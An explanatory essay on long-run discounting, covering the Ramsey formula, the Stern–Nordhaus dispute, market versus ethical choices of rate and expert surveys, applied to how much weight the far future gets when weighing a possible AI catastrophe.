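# Long-run discount rates and the weighing of AI catastrophe

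## What discounting does to outcomes centuries ahead

Discounting means counting a future cost or benefit for less than the same cost or benefit today. Companies use it to decide whether to build a factory, investors to price a bond, and governments to compare the cost of a sea wall with the floods it will prevent over the next eighty years. The discount rate is the percentage by which the value is reduced for each year of delay. Changing the rate by one percentage point seldom alters the decision on a project that pays off in five years, but it can change the present value of a benefit two hundred years away by a factor of seven.

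Economists have debated long-run discounting mostly in connection with climate change, where people pay now for benefits to their descendants. Artificial intelligence raises a related problem, because advanced AI may bring large benefits within years, and many researchers think it may also cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control or prospects (an "AI catastrophe"). How bad such a catastrophe would be depends a good deal on how much weight the centuries after it receive, which the long-run discount rate determines.

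### Present value and the discount factor

The present value of a future sum is the amount today that is worth just as much. If the discount rate is 2 percent, $102 next year has a present value of $100. The discount factor is the present value of a single unit t years from now. For a yearly rate r, it equals 1/(1 + r)^t.

Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, defines the discount factor as the most that society should give up now to gain one more unit at a later date. At a discount rate of 1 percent, the factor for a delay of 200 years is about 0.14. A project that returns a dollar in 200 years is therefore worth funding if it costs 10 cents today, but not if it costs 20 cents.

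Present value of $1 million, by discount rate and delay:

| Discount rate | 100 years away | 200 years away | 500 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $370,000 | $137,000 | $6,900 |
| 2% | $138,000 | $19,000 | $50 |
| 2.6% | $77,000 | $5,900 | $2.67 |
| 7% | $1,150 | $1.33 | two billionths of a dollar |

All four rates come from US guidance or published research. US budget officials have recommended a range from 1 to 7 percent for policies that affect later generations, and US guidance of 2023 set the 2 percent rate. In *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2014) inferred from house prices that the rate for payments a century away is at most 2.6 percent. According to *Circular A-4* (2025), an article on the revision, earlier US guidance used 7 percent, an estimate of the return to capital, as a discount rate.

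The effect of a difference in discount rates grows over time because each year's discount applies to what the earlier years have left. Raising the rate from 1 to 2 percent divides the present value by 2.7 over one century, by 7 over two and by almost 140 over five. *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* (2013) points out that, with a constant rate, society can approve a project with a benefit 200 years away and reject one with the same benefit 300 years away. At 2 percent, $1 million has a present value of $19,000 if it arrives in 200 years and $2,600 if it arrives in 300, so paying $10,000 for it today is worthwhile only in the first case. Yet few people feel that the earlier generation has a much stronger claim on them than the later one.

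### The Ramsey formula

One can take a discount rate from market interest rates or derive it from the reasons for valuing later goods less. Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, separates two such reasons. Some people hold that welfare itself matters less when it comes later. Also, if the economy keeps growing, later people will be richer, so an extra dollar will do them less good. The formula that combines the two reasons goes back to a 1928 paper by the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey.

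Its derivation takes only a few lines. Suppose that a person who consumes an amount c enjoys welfare u(c), and that society multiplies welfare t years ahead by e^(−ρt). Here ρ (rho) is the pure rate of time preference, the rate at which welfare loses weight only because it comes later. Write u′(c) for the welfare that one more unit of consumption adds. Then an extra unit today adds u′(c₀), an extra unit at time t adds e^(−ρt) u′(cₜ), and the discount factor is the second divided by the first:

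R(t) = e^(−ρt) × u′(cₜ) / u′(c₀)

Economists usually assume that u′(c) = c^(−η). The number η (eta) measures how quickly an extra unit loses value as people grow richer: when consumption doubles, the value of an extra unit falls to a half if η is 1 and to a quarter if η is 2. If consumption per person grows at a yearly rate g, then cₜ = c₀e^(gt), and the ratio of the two u′ terms is e^(−ηgt). So

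R(t) = e^(−ρt) × e^(−ηgt) = e^(−(ρ + ηg)t)

A constant discount rate r, with continuous compounding, gives a discount factor of e^(−rt). Hence r = ρ + ηg.

Greaves's *Discounting for climate change*, an earlier draft of the same survey, lists these values for the American climate economist William Nordhaus: ρ of 1 percent, η of 2 and g of 2 percent, which make r 5 percent. After a century of 2 percent growth, people are 7.4 times as rich as today. With η at 2, an extra dollar does them 1/55 as much good as it does people now. Impatience (ρ) divides its value by another 2.7, so $1 million a hundred years away is worth about $6,700 today. Most of this reduction comes from the recipients' expected wealth rather than from impatience.

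Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government, used a pure time preference rate of 0.1 percent, an elasticity of marginal utility of 1 and consumption growth of 1.3 percent, which give a discount rate of 1.4 percent. At that rate, the same million is worth about $247,000 today, or 37 times the earlier figure.

The wealth term can also be negative. If consumption shrank by 1 percent a year, Nordhaus's other two values would give a discount rate of minus 1 percent, and a unit of goods would be worth more later than now. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) builds this into its estimates by running many simulated futures, each with its own growth path and discount rates, so damage counts for more in poorer futures.

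The derivation assumes that future growth is known, but it is uncertain. If growth varies randomly from year to year with standard deviation s, Groom, Drupp and colleagues (2022), in *The Future, Now*, subtract ½η(η + 1)s² from the rate. With s at 3 percent and η at 1, this correction is less than a tenth of a percentage point, though rare and very large disasters can make it much larger. Economists seem to think that the simple formula gives too high a rate. When Drupp and others surveyed experts on discounting, the experts' values for ρ, η and g implied a mean rate of 3.48 percent, but the rates they recommended directly averaged 2.27 percent.

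### Goods and welfare

The formula contains two discount rates, and conflating them causes much confusion. In *Discounting*, a review of the basic economics, Heal calls them the consumption discount rate, r, which applies to goods and money, and the utility discount rate, ρ, which applies to welfare (health, pleasure, pain, years of life).

Greaves uses a headache as an example of welfare. Someone alive in 200 years may be so rich that an extra $100 means nothing to them, which is a good reason to discount the $100. But their headache will hurt as much as one does today, and only pure time preference, not economic growth, could be a reason to care about it less. Nordhaus's values discount goods at 5 percent a year and welfare at 1 percent. At those rates, $1 million of goods two centuries away has a present value of $45, while a million years of life at the same distance, each as good as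 a year today, count for as much as 135,000 years now.

A cost-benefit analysis expresses the headache in money and discounts the money at r. The price has to be what people at the time will pay to be rid of a headache. Richer people will pay more, and in the model above the sum grows by ηg a year, so discounting it at ρ + ηg leaves a net rate of exactly ρ. An analyst who uses today's price for a harm in 2226 and discounts it at 5 percent has accounted for growing wealth in the discount rate but not in the price.

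### Real interest rates and risk premiums

People who prefer to take the discount rate from markets have to choose which asset to take it from, since different assets earn very different returns. An asset's market-implied rate is the discount rate at which the present value of its expected payments equals its current price. If a claim to $100 in ten years sells for $82 today, its implied rate is 2 percent.

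The real interest rate is the ordinary interest rate minus expected inflation, the part that only makes up for rising prices. The real rate is the one that matters for the distant future, because the question is how many future goods are worth a given quantity of goods now. US government bonds returned 4.6 percent a year from 1900 to 2025, according to *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026). Prices rose by 2.9 percent a year over the same period, and the real return was 1.6 percent.

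OMB's *Circular A-4 Appendix* (2023), from the White House budget office, shows how officials turn such figures into a discount rate. For 2003 to 2022 OMB took the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. For the ten years before that, when data on such bonds were lacking, it took the yield on ordinary ten-year notes and subtracted inflation. The thirty-year average was 1.7 percent. OMB added 0.3 points to move to a different price index and arrived at 2 percent. (It rescinded the guidance in February 2025, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records.)

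Dimson and colleagues put the return on US shares at 6.6 percent a year after inflation since 1900, compared with 0.5 percent for Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the government. Over those 126 years, a dollar in shares grew to $3,296 in purchasing power, and a dollar in bills to $1.80. Much of the difference is a risk premium, the extra return that investors require for holding an asset with uncertain payments. They require it especially for assets that tend to pay badly in hard times, when losing a dollar hurts most.

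So a market-implied rate combines compensation for waiting with compensation for risk. The housing estimate of 2.6 percent also includes some risk premium, because rents are risky. Using the return on shares to discount other benefits assumes that those benefits are risky in the same way. That is far from obvious for protection against a disaster, whose benefits may be largest when everything else goes badly.

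### The choice that AI poses

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, describes the prospect of advanced AI in terms most economists who write on it would accept. AI much better than people at most tasks could bring nearly free clean energy, cures for cancer and an era of abundance. It could also kill everyone, through human misuse or because people lose control of it. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Societies can move fast and collect the benefits early, or they can lower the risk by delaying or spending on safety, which means giving up some of those benefits.

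Climate harm is distant, but in Jones's model the danger from AI comes 5 to 20 years from now, soon enough that discounting for the delay makes little difference. Most of what humanity would lose is still far in the future, because it consists of the later years in which people would otherwise have lived.

The size of that loss depends heavily on the discount rate. Suppose that without a catastrophe, welfare would continue at its present level indefinitely. At a rate of 1 percent on welfare, everything after today is worth 100 years of present welfare (one year divided by 0.01). A catastrophe in ten years would destroy about 90 of those 100 years, and one in twenty years would destroy about 82. At a rate of 0.1 percent, the future is worth 1,000 years of present welfare, and a catastrophe in ten years would destroy about 990 of them. At 7 percent, the future is worth about 14 years, and the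 same catastrophe would destroy about 7. Delaying the catastrophe from ten years to twenty therefore reduces the loss by about a tenth at the 1 percent rate, while raising the rate from 0.1 to 7 percent reduces it by a factor of about 140.

The discount rate also determines whether distant centuries matter to the decision. At 0.1 percent, nine-tenths of W lies more than a hundred years ahead. At 1 percent the share is a little over a third, and at 7 percent it is about a thousandth, so extinction counts as hardly worse than losing the next few decades.

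There are five competing positions on how to weigh outcomes centuries ahead. Nordhaus and others take the discount rate from markets, arguing that market returns show what people will actually give up for the future and what else their money could earn. Stern and many philosophers set the rate on ethical grounds and give later generations' welfare the same weight as the present generation's, or nearly the same. Economists who follow Martin Weitzman use a rate that falls with distance in time, because nobody knows how fast economies will grow over the coming centuries. Jones argues, as do Shulman and Thornley in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, that the danger to people now alive already justifies much more spending on prevention, whatever weight the unborn receive. Longtermists such as Toby Ord and William MacAskill stress the trillions of people who may yet live, and hold that the long future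 should count in full, discounted only for the chance that humanity dies out before reaching it.

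## The case for taking the rate from markets

Nordhaus made the best-known case for market rates in a 2007 review of the *Stern Review* (2006), a report on climate change that called for large and immediate cuts in emissions. Nordhaus's own model favoured cuts that began modestly and deepened over the century, a difference Nordhaus attributed mostly to the discount rate. Tol and Yohe (2006) likewise attributed the report's high damage estimates to a very low discount rate, though they also accused Stern's team of counting risk twice and of assuming that societies would stay equally vulnerable to the climate for two centuries or more.

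### The two sets of numbers

| | Stern | Nordhaus (2007) |
|---|---|---|
| Pure rate of time preference (ρ) | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| η | 1 | 2 |
| Growth of consumption per person (g) | 1.3% | 2% |
| Discount rate (r = ρ + ηg) | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Present value of $1 million in 100 years | $249,000 | $4,700 |

The present values assume yearly compounding, so Stern's is slightly above the $247,000 given earlier. Greaves lists Nordhaus's ρ as 1 percent, but the figure in the 2007 dispute was 1.5 percent.

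Both discount rates are simplifications. Stern's team simulated many possible growth paths and applied an η of 1 to each, according to the British Treasury guidance note *Intergenerational wealth transfers and social discounting* (Lowe 2008). Each path therefore had its own discount rate, and 1.4 percent is roughly the rate the formula gives for average growth.

Stern and Nordhaus also meant different things by ρ. Stern used it for the yearly chance that some disaster unrelated to climate policy wipes out humanity. His team accepted no other reason for giving later welfare less weight. His rate of 0.1 percent implies a chance of almost 10 percent that humanity dies out within a century. Nordhaus chose ρ and η together so that the formula would reproduce the returns that investors actually earn. His ρ of 1.5 percent was not an estimate of extinction risk, and if it were, it would imply a 78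 percent chance of extinction within a century.

Pure time preference accounts for only about a third of the gap between 1.4 and 5.5 percent. If Stern had used a ρ of 1.5 percent and kept the other values, the discount rate would have been 2.8 percent and the million dollars would have been worth $63,000. Doubling η as well lowers the value to $18,000, and faster growth accounts for the rest of the gap. Stern's team similarly noted that an η of 1.5 and growth of 2.5 percent give a discount rate of 3.75 percent even with a ρ of zero.

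Nordhaus could accept a ρ near zero if η rose to compensate. With ρ at 0.1 percent and growth at 2 percent, an η of 2.7 gives 5.5 percent again. This pair of values discounts goods at the same rate as Nordhaus's own pair but discounts welfare at 0.1 percent a year instead of 1.5. So market returns can at best determine r, not how r divides between impatience and rising wealth.

To show what was wrong with Stern's combination of ρ and η, Nordhaus imagined that scientists discover a wrinkle in the climate system that will reduce world consumption by 0.1 percent every year forever, starting in 2200. Stern's values would justify paying up to 56 percent of one year's world consumption today to remove it, while Nordhaus's would justify about 0.003 percent. The first figure looks absurd, since the people protected would be some twelve times as rich as those who pay, but most of the absurdity comes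 from η. If η is raised to 2 and Stern's ρ and growth rate are kept, the figure falls to about half a percent. The example is therefore a good argument against combining a very low ρ with an η of 1, but a much weaker one against a low ρ as such.

### What else the money could earn

The opportunity-cost argument is the strongest part of the market case, because it does not depend on caring less about later people. Suppose a sea wall would prevent $1 million of flood damage in a hundred years. At Stern's rate, it is worth building if it costs no more than $249,000. But if capital earns 5.5 percent, $249,000 invested today would grow to about $53 million in that time. The people living then would surely prefer the $53 million, even with the flood. A project that earns less than the market return leaves the future poorer than it could have been, so someone who cares a great deal about the future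 has even more reason to turn it down.

Nordhaus also argued that, in practice, governments negotiating over emissions compare the gains with what their money would earn in their own capital markets. A rate that a philosopher or the British Treasury finds ethically acceptable does not change those returns.

The argument assumes that the money would otherwise have been invested. If people pay for the wall by taking fewer holidays, no investment is lost, and the $53 million would not have been earned anyway. A defender can answer that a government able to build the wall could have invested the money instead. It could have, but the fair comparison is with what the government would have done, and few governments set money aside for a hundred years.

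### Savers' preferences and the people who cannot save

The other argument for market rates is that people's own choices should determine how the present is weighed against the future. People show how they weigh the two when they save, borrow and buy shares. If they will give up a dollar now only for a return of 5.5 percent, a government that spends their taxes on projects returning 1.4 percent makes them accept terms they refuse in their own lives. Nordhaus objected that Stern had acted as a planner for the whole world and put one set of ethical views in place of everyone else's.

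Beckerman and Hepburn (2007) offer some philosophical support for this in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*. They criticised Stern's team for ignoring agent-relative ethics, the view that people may rightly care more about those close to them than about strangers. The view goes back at least to David Hume, and Beckerman and Hepburn thought it probably close to what most people around the world believe about later generations. It would justify discounting those generations' welfare to some extent.

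Actual saving rates also seem hard to reconcile with a very low ρ. Kenneth Arrow used a simple growth model in which output is proportional to capital and, if ρ is zero, the best share of income to save is 1/η. With Stern's η of 1, people should save everything they earn, and with an η of 1.5, they should save two-thirds. Arrow suggested a ρ of about 1 percent to bring the saving rate down to a plausible level. Stern's team called this fix ad hoc and pointed out that other features of an economy can also lower the best saving rate, such as technical progress, which makes later people richer even if nobody saves for them. The reply seems right, but anyone who sets ρ near zero still has to explain why the same reasoning does not imply that people should do much more saving of every kind.

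The most common objection to this part of the case is that market rates reflect only the people now alive, since people who will be born in 2200 cannot lend or borrow today. Stern's team argued that a person's saving partly reflects the chance of dying before enjoying the money, which justifies that person's impatience but not the impatience of a society that expects to continue. They concluded that savers' choices are good evidence for projects that affect only the present generation but have limited relevance for choices across centuries.

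Defenders of market rates reply that living people do care about their descendants, and that the money they save to leave to their children affects interest rates like any other saving. They add that an economist who sets ρ at 0.1 percent is also alive today and was not chosen by later generations to represent them. If savers do neglect the future, defenders would raise investment of every kind until its return falls, rather than approve low-return climate projects while higher-return projects go unfunded.

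The last reply is the best of the three, because it returns to opportunity cost and does not rely on savers being right. The reply about bequests is weaker. Parents save for their children and perhaps their grandchildren, so markets provide little direct evidence of how much anyone cares about people living two hundred years from now. A single saver also cannot do much for those people. Someone might gladly contribute to the safety of the twenty-third century if everybody else did, but a savings account gives them no way to make their contribution depend on other people's.

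The argument from opportunity cost can support a higher market rate than the argument from respect for savers' preferences. If capital earns 5.5 percent and taxes take a third of that return, society gives up 5.5 percent when it forgoes an investment, but savers receive only about 3.7 percent for waiting. A million dollars a century from now is worth $4,700 today at 5.5 percent and $26,000 at 3.7 percent.

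### The rates in Nordhaus's model today

Nordhaus's model, DICE (the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), links economic growth, emissions, warming and damage. Governments have used it to estimate the social cost of carbon, the discounted harm from one more ton of carbon dioxide. The current version dates from 2023, and Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) added an AI sector to it in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*.

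*Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus 2023), the working paper that introduced this version, set ρ and η to match market interest rates and returns on capital. Because interest rates had fallen, it cut ρ from 1.5 to 1 percent and raised η from 1.45 to 1.5. The average discount rate up to 2100 dropped from 4.2 to 3.9 percent.

The published article, *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus 2024), replaced that calculation with one that deals with risk directly. It starts from a risk-free real return of 2 percent and adds a share of the 5-point risk premium earned by investments in the economy as a whole. The share depends on the "climate beta" of climate projects, which measures how far their payoffs rise and fall with the economy. A beta of 0 means no connection, and a beta of 1 means that cutting emissions is as risky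 as investing in the economy generally. Barrage and Nordhaus chose 0.5, so the near-term discount rate is 2 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5 percent.

The rate is then reduced for more distant benefits, to allow for uncertain growth. The reduction is ½η²σ²t, where t is the number of years ahead and σ is the uncertainty in long-run growth, taken to be about one percentage point a year in either direction. With an η of 1, the rate would fall by half a percentage point for a benefit 100 years away and by a full point for one 200 years away. The reduction grows with time because an error in the trend builds up each year.

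The market approach has moved some way towards Stern since 2007, for reasons unrelated to ethics. Newell, Pizer and Prest, in *A Discounting Rule for the Social Cost of Carbon*, also work from market evidence. They choose ρ and η to fit both the interest rates expected at different dates and the uncertainty about growth.

The discount rate still has a very large effect on the results. In DICE, the social cost of carbon in 2020 is $66 a ton under current policies. When Barrage and Nordhaus fixed the rate, the cost was $32 at 5 percent, $176 at 2 percent, and $485 at 1 percent. Limiting warming to 2°C passes the model's cost-benefit test at a 2 percent rate but fails it at the standard rates. Adding AI does not seem to change this much. Ye and colleagues found that the discount rate and the assumed damage from warming were the main influences on the best carbon price, ahead of anything specific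 to AI's emissions.

Barrage and Nordhaus describe the evidence for the climate beta as thin and the right treatment of taxes as a vexing problem. The near-term rate would be 2 percent at a beta of 0 and 7 percent at a beta of 1. Held for a century, those rates give present values that differ by a factor of 120, compared with 53 for Stern's and Nordhaus's original rates. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, shared the doubts about Stern's low rate but also stressed how unsure economists are about which interest rate to use for climate. An analyst who takes the rate from markets still has to use judgement, but much of it concerns how to measure risk rather than ethics.

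In their working paper, Barrage and Nordhaus deny that they are defending the present distribution of income, whether between countries or over time, and compare themselves to a marine biologist who passes no moral judgement on what whales eat. That is reasonable when describing an economy, but a government that wants to use the model to work out what it owes to later generations needs a further argument. The best one available is that it could make those generations better off by investing.

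### A fund for the people who bear the harm

Suppose that a wall to prevent the $1 million flood would cost $10,000 today. At 5.5 percent, $10,000 invested now becomes $2.1 million in a hundred years. If the present generation invests the money instead of building the wall, people a century from now can repair the damage and have $1.1 million left. They would be better off than if the wall had been built, so they seem to have no grounds for complaint.

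This argument works well for ordinary property damage, provided that somebody actually sets up the fund. In cost-benefit analysis, a policy usually passes if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. If the present generation spends the $10,000 on itself, the later one suffers the flood without compensation. Even if the fund is set up, governments could spend it on other things over the course of the century.

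Some harms are also beyond repair. Stern's team accepted that one kind of capital can often make up for another, so a generation left with less copper but better schools may be just as well off. They did not think this held for a tolerable climate and the other natural systems that keep people alive. A fund would be little use to people who had lost these, because nobody could sell them a replacement.

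With extinction the argument fails altogether, because nobody is left to compensate. Suppose that spending $100 billion on safety would cut the chance that AI wipes out humanity from 5 percent to 4.9 percent. If the same money were invested at 5.5 percent a year instead, it would grow to about $21 trillion in a century. In the 95 percent of cases where humanity survives, the $21 trillion goes to people who escaped the harm. In the other 5 percent nobody is alive to collect it, however high the return or large the fund.

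The compensation argument applies only slightly better to an AI catastrophe in which people survive but permanently lose control. The fund could compensate them only if they still owned it and could decide how to spend it, but ownership and control of the fund are part of what they would have lost.

Defenders of market rates can still point out that the $21 trillion is a real cost of the safety programme in every future where humanity survives, and that the market return is a sensible way to measure that cost. But the return doesn't measure how much a slightly better chance of there being any later people is worth. One way to estimate that value, which Jones uses, is to ask what people now alive would pay for their own safety.

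Opportunity cost also applies between ways of preventing extinction. Money spent on AI safety can't be spent on pandemic defence, so funders should prefer the project that buys more protection per dollar, at any discount rate. They may also do better to wait. A dollar invested at 5.5 percent becomes $1.71 in ten years, so waiting is better if a dollar of safety work will then do more than 59 percent as much good as it does today. For a danger two centuries away, such as a large asteroid, that can be a strong reason to invest first and build the defences later. The reason is much weaker for AI if Jones is right that the danger comes within 5 to 20 years, because the catastrophe could happen before the money is spent.

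## The case for setting the rate on ethical grounds

A market return shows what else a government's money could earn, but not how much the welfare of people born in 2200 should count. Most of those who set the rate on ethical grounds think these people's welfare should count as much as anyone's. They accept discounting future money because people are expected to be richer, and object only to pure time preference (ρ), which discounts welfare just because it comes later.

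Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, held that when people live cannot affect the value of their happiness from an impartial point of view. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency, and special obligations*, quotes two economists who agreed. Frank Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weak imagination, and Arthur Pigou thought impatient people had a defective "telescopic faculty". The view is not confined to utilitarians. John Rawls, their best-known critic, also rejected pure time preference, and the philosopher Simon Caney compares it to discrimination by race or class, because a person's date of birth does not make them more needy or deserving.

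The economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit set out the case most fully in a 1992 paper, "Against the Social Discount Rate". Parfit had already attacked discounting in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, a chapter on whether policymakers may care less about remote effects, such as deaths from escaped radiation. Cowen and Parfit pointed out that at a discount rate of 5 percent, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. They asked readers to imagine learning, at twenty-one, that they would soon die of cancer because Cleopatra wanted a second helping of dessert.

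Cowen and Parfit then considered the reasons people give for discounting. They accepted that several matter, but argued that each concerns something that only tends to accompany the passage of time, and that an analyst should therefore account for directly.

### Uncertainty, opportunity cost and democracy

Distant benefits are often less certain, but Cowen and Parfit argued that one should account for this by multiplying each benefit by its probability, which does not fall by the same percentage every year for every kind of effect. Physicists can predict the radioactivity of buried waste for thousands of years, while nobody knows whether a city will need its airport in fifty years. A single discount rate would overstate the uncertainty about the waste or understate the uncertainty about the airport.

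Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, defends welfare discounting against this objection as a way to allow for events that the analyst's model leaves out. The resulting rate would usually be lower than the rates economists infer from behaviour. This is closer to Parfit's position than it sounds. If some disaster would wipe out every benefit in the model, and its yearly chance is constant, then discounting a future benefit at that yearly chance is the same as multiplying it by the probability that the disaster hasn't happened by then. Stern's ρ of 0.1 percent works this way.

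Parfit answered the argument from opportunity cost by pointing out that some benefits cannot be reinvested. An airport might destroy a beautiful valley, for example, and nobody can invest this year's enjoyment of the valley to get more of it in 2100. A fund can make it cheaper to compensate people for later harms, but those harms are just as bad as the same harms today.

The argument from democracy is that voters care less about the remote future and that an elected government should respect their view. Cowen and Parfit separated the question of whether a community is right to care less from the question of whether its government should overrule it if it does. Democracy is relevant only to the second question, because citizens cannot work out how much the year 2200 matters by counting votes.

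Impatience is easier to defend within a person's own life than across generations. *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across generations* (2019), a post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, starts from preference utilitarianism, the view that what matters is whether people get what they want. On this view, someone's wish for their basketball team to win sooner rather than later counts even if they can't defend it, just as their support for the team does. The argument doesn't work across generations, because the people who would wait are not the people who would benefit.

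### The savings that a zero ρ demands

The most serious objection to a ρ of zero is that it would require enormous sacrifices. Tjalling Koopmans showed in 1960 that some natural-looking conditions for ranking endless streams of consumption already imply some impatience. In Kenneth Arrow's example of the moral problem, each unit of consumption the present generation gives up provides every later generation with a little more. With ρ at zero, almost any sacrifice is worthwhile, because the gains never stop. If each later generation has the same opportunity, each should give up nearly everything, so nobody enjoys the gains.

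Arrow's savings rate of two-thirds comes from a less extreme case, and it follows from the Ramsey formula. Suppose that all income comes from capital, which always earns a return r. If people save a share s of their income, capital and consumption both grow at the rate g = s × r. On the best path, the return on capital equals the discount rate, so r = ρ + ηg. Putting s × r in place of g gives

s = (r − ρ) / (ηr)

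If ρ is zero, r cancels and s = 1/η, the share given earlier. Mogensen's *The only ethical argument for positive δ* (2022) quotes Arrow, who called a share of two-thirds an "incredible and unacceptable strain" on the present generation.

Best share of income to save if capital earns 5 percent:

| η | ρ = 0 | ρ = 1% | ρ = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 53% | 47% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 35% |
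| 3 | 33% | 27% | 23% |

The world actually saves about a quarter of its income. In this model, people still save more than half of their income under Arrow's remedy of a ρ of about 1 percent if η is 1.5. Doubling η to 3 lowers saving much more, even with ρ at zero. People then save a third of their income, consumption grows by about 1.7 percent a year, and after a century their descendants are about five times as rich. An extra unit of consumption does those descendants only about 1/150 as much good as it does people now, so there is little reason to save more for them.

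A high η also has consequences for how people should share wealth today. A dollar does ten times as much good for someone with a tenth of the income if η is 1, and a thousand times as much if η is 3. An economist who uses an η of 3 to spare the present generation from sacrifice should, to be consistent, also support huge transfers from rich countries to poor ones. A higher η also doesn't limit what people today might have to give up to protect later people's lives or health, because those are welfare, which only ρ discounts.

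Parfit argued instead that if no generation has to give up more than a certain amount for its successors, we should say so and cap the sacrifice. Suppose we could prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one much later, at the same cost. Preventing the major one demands no extra sacrifice, but a discount rate can still rank it below preventing the minor one. Parfit's answer seems right. Deciding where to set the cap is hard, but a programme that costs 1 percent of income is well below any plausible cap.

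### Partiality towards nearer generations

Beckerman and Hepburn argued that if it is permissible to care more about those close to us, perhaps a generation may care more about the next one than about those that follow. Stern described this as the only ethical argument with some force for a positive rate of pure time preference (ρ). Mogensen calls the idea "discounting for kinship" and defends it in part. Caney argues that later people have equal moral status, but Mogensen replies that a man who cares most about his wife does not think other people have a lower status.

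Parfit's view that special relationships make no difference when someone inflicts grave harm is hard to accept. Many people think a driver may divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one, but would judge differently if the one were the driver's own child. Parfit's stronger objection is that we owe something to complete strangers and should not care less about our own descendants than about them. Kinship therefore cannot justify a constant yearly discount.

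Mogensen accepts this limit. At 1.5 percent a year, the welfare of people living in 500 years gets a weight of about 1/1,710. Anyone who gives descendants so little weight would also have to value a benefit to one of us above the same benefit to 1,710 strangers alive today, which Mogensen considers too much clan loyalty. Mogensen suggests that the weight should never fall below about 1/500. With a ρ of 1.5 percent, the weight reaches that level after about 417 years, and ρ would then have to drop to zero. If humanity lasted a million years at its present size and welfare, the first 417 years would be worth 67 years of present welfare, and the rest about 2,000. The far future could therefore still dominate the decision, although Mogensen does not conclude that people now must make extreme sacrifices for it.

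Another difficulty is that kinship connects people only to their own descendants. When Norwegians choose between helping poor people in Bangladesh now and protecting Bangladeshis a century from now, both groups are strangers to most of them, so kinship gives them no reason to prefer either. Mogensen's solution is to ask what humanity as a whole should do about problems that require international coordination, such as climate change and risks from AI. Everyone born later will descend from someone in that group. Mogensen compares this to two parents, each with a drowning child, who can rescue people only by working together. Together they have most reason to save both children rather than one child and a stranger, though neither has any special tie to the other's child. It is much less clear that eight billion people with no common way of making decisions can have reasons as a group, and Mogensen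 leaves that question open. A company or government acting alone could not use the argument in this form.

The Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath bases duties between generations on reciprocity instead. Generations cooperate much as in a pension scheme, where workers support the retired and expect the next generation to support them. If duties come from such cooperation, people presumably owe most to the generations next to them. Heath also defends a positive ρ, partly because a zero rate has such radical consequences. Reciprocity can explain why people should not run down the capital their children will need, but it explains much less well why they should avoid harms that skip several generations, since the victims could never have done anything for them. Human extinction would end the cooperation, so even a generation that cared only about its immediate successors would have some reason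 to prevent it.

Lloyd goes further and argues that closeness in time itself strengthens the duty to save people, whatever their relationship to us. In Lloyd's example, someone in a bunker can stop one of two missiles. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 in seventy years. Many people Lloyd has discussed the case with would stop the first. That preference for nearer lives requires a ρ of only about 0.26 percent, far below the 1.5 percent that Nordhaus used in 2007.

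Surveys of the public give different answers depending on the question. In a 2003 study that Lloyd discusses, the psychologist Shane Frederick found that 64 percent of respondents thought a death from pollution next year and one in 100 years were equally bad. But when he asked how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to match one that saves 100 lives this year, the median answer was 324, which implies a ρ of about 1.2 percent. Lloyd explains the difference by distinguishing how bad an outcome is from how strong the duty to prevent it is. Frederick suspected that people took the question as a hint that later lives should count for less, and that they doubted the distant lives would be saved. If they did doubt it, part of the 1.2 percent reflects uncertainty rather than time preference.

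### What economists and philosophers recommend

In *Discounting disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed economists who had published on discounting in leading journals since 2000. They asked each to imagine advising an international organisation on public projects with effects more than 100 years ahead. The economists gave separate figures for ρ, η, growth, the risk-free interest rate and the discount rate they would recommend. In *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (2023), Nesje, Drupp and colleagues put the same questions to philosophers.

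| | Economists (2014) | Philosophers (2016–17) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts identified | 627 | 46 |
| Took part | 197 | 29 |
| Gave figures | 185 | 15 |
| Chose a ρ of zero | 25% | 64% |
| Median ρ | 0.5% | 0% |
| Mean ρ | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Median recommended discount rate | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Mean weight on ethical considerations | 61.5% | 78.5% |

The economists' values of ρ ranged from 0 to 8 percent. Zero was the most common answer, and 38 percent of the economists chose a value no higher than Stern's. But Drupp and colleagues rejected the UN climate panel's claim that experts broadly agree on a rate at or near zero. The economists recommended discount rates from 0 to 10 percent, and 68 percent of them recommended a rate between 1 and 3 percent. More than three-quarters found 2 percent acceptable, even if it was not their first choice. In a working version of the paper, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues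 (2016) found that 30 percent of the economists recommended Stern's 1.4 percent or less, while 9 percent recommended at least 4.5 percent, a rate Nordhaus used in 2008.

Economists who put more weight on justice towards later generations tended to recommend lower rates. The estimated gap between relying only on ethics and relying only on market returns was about 2 percentage points.

The philosophers' figures are much less reliable because only fourteen of them gave a value for ρ, and the 64 percent who chose zero were nine people. Almost all the philosophers who took part wrote comments instead, and several objected to reducing duties to later generations to a few parameters. In both groups, the most common reason for a positive ρ was the chance of extinction.

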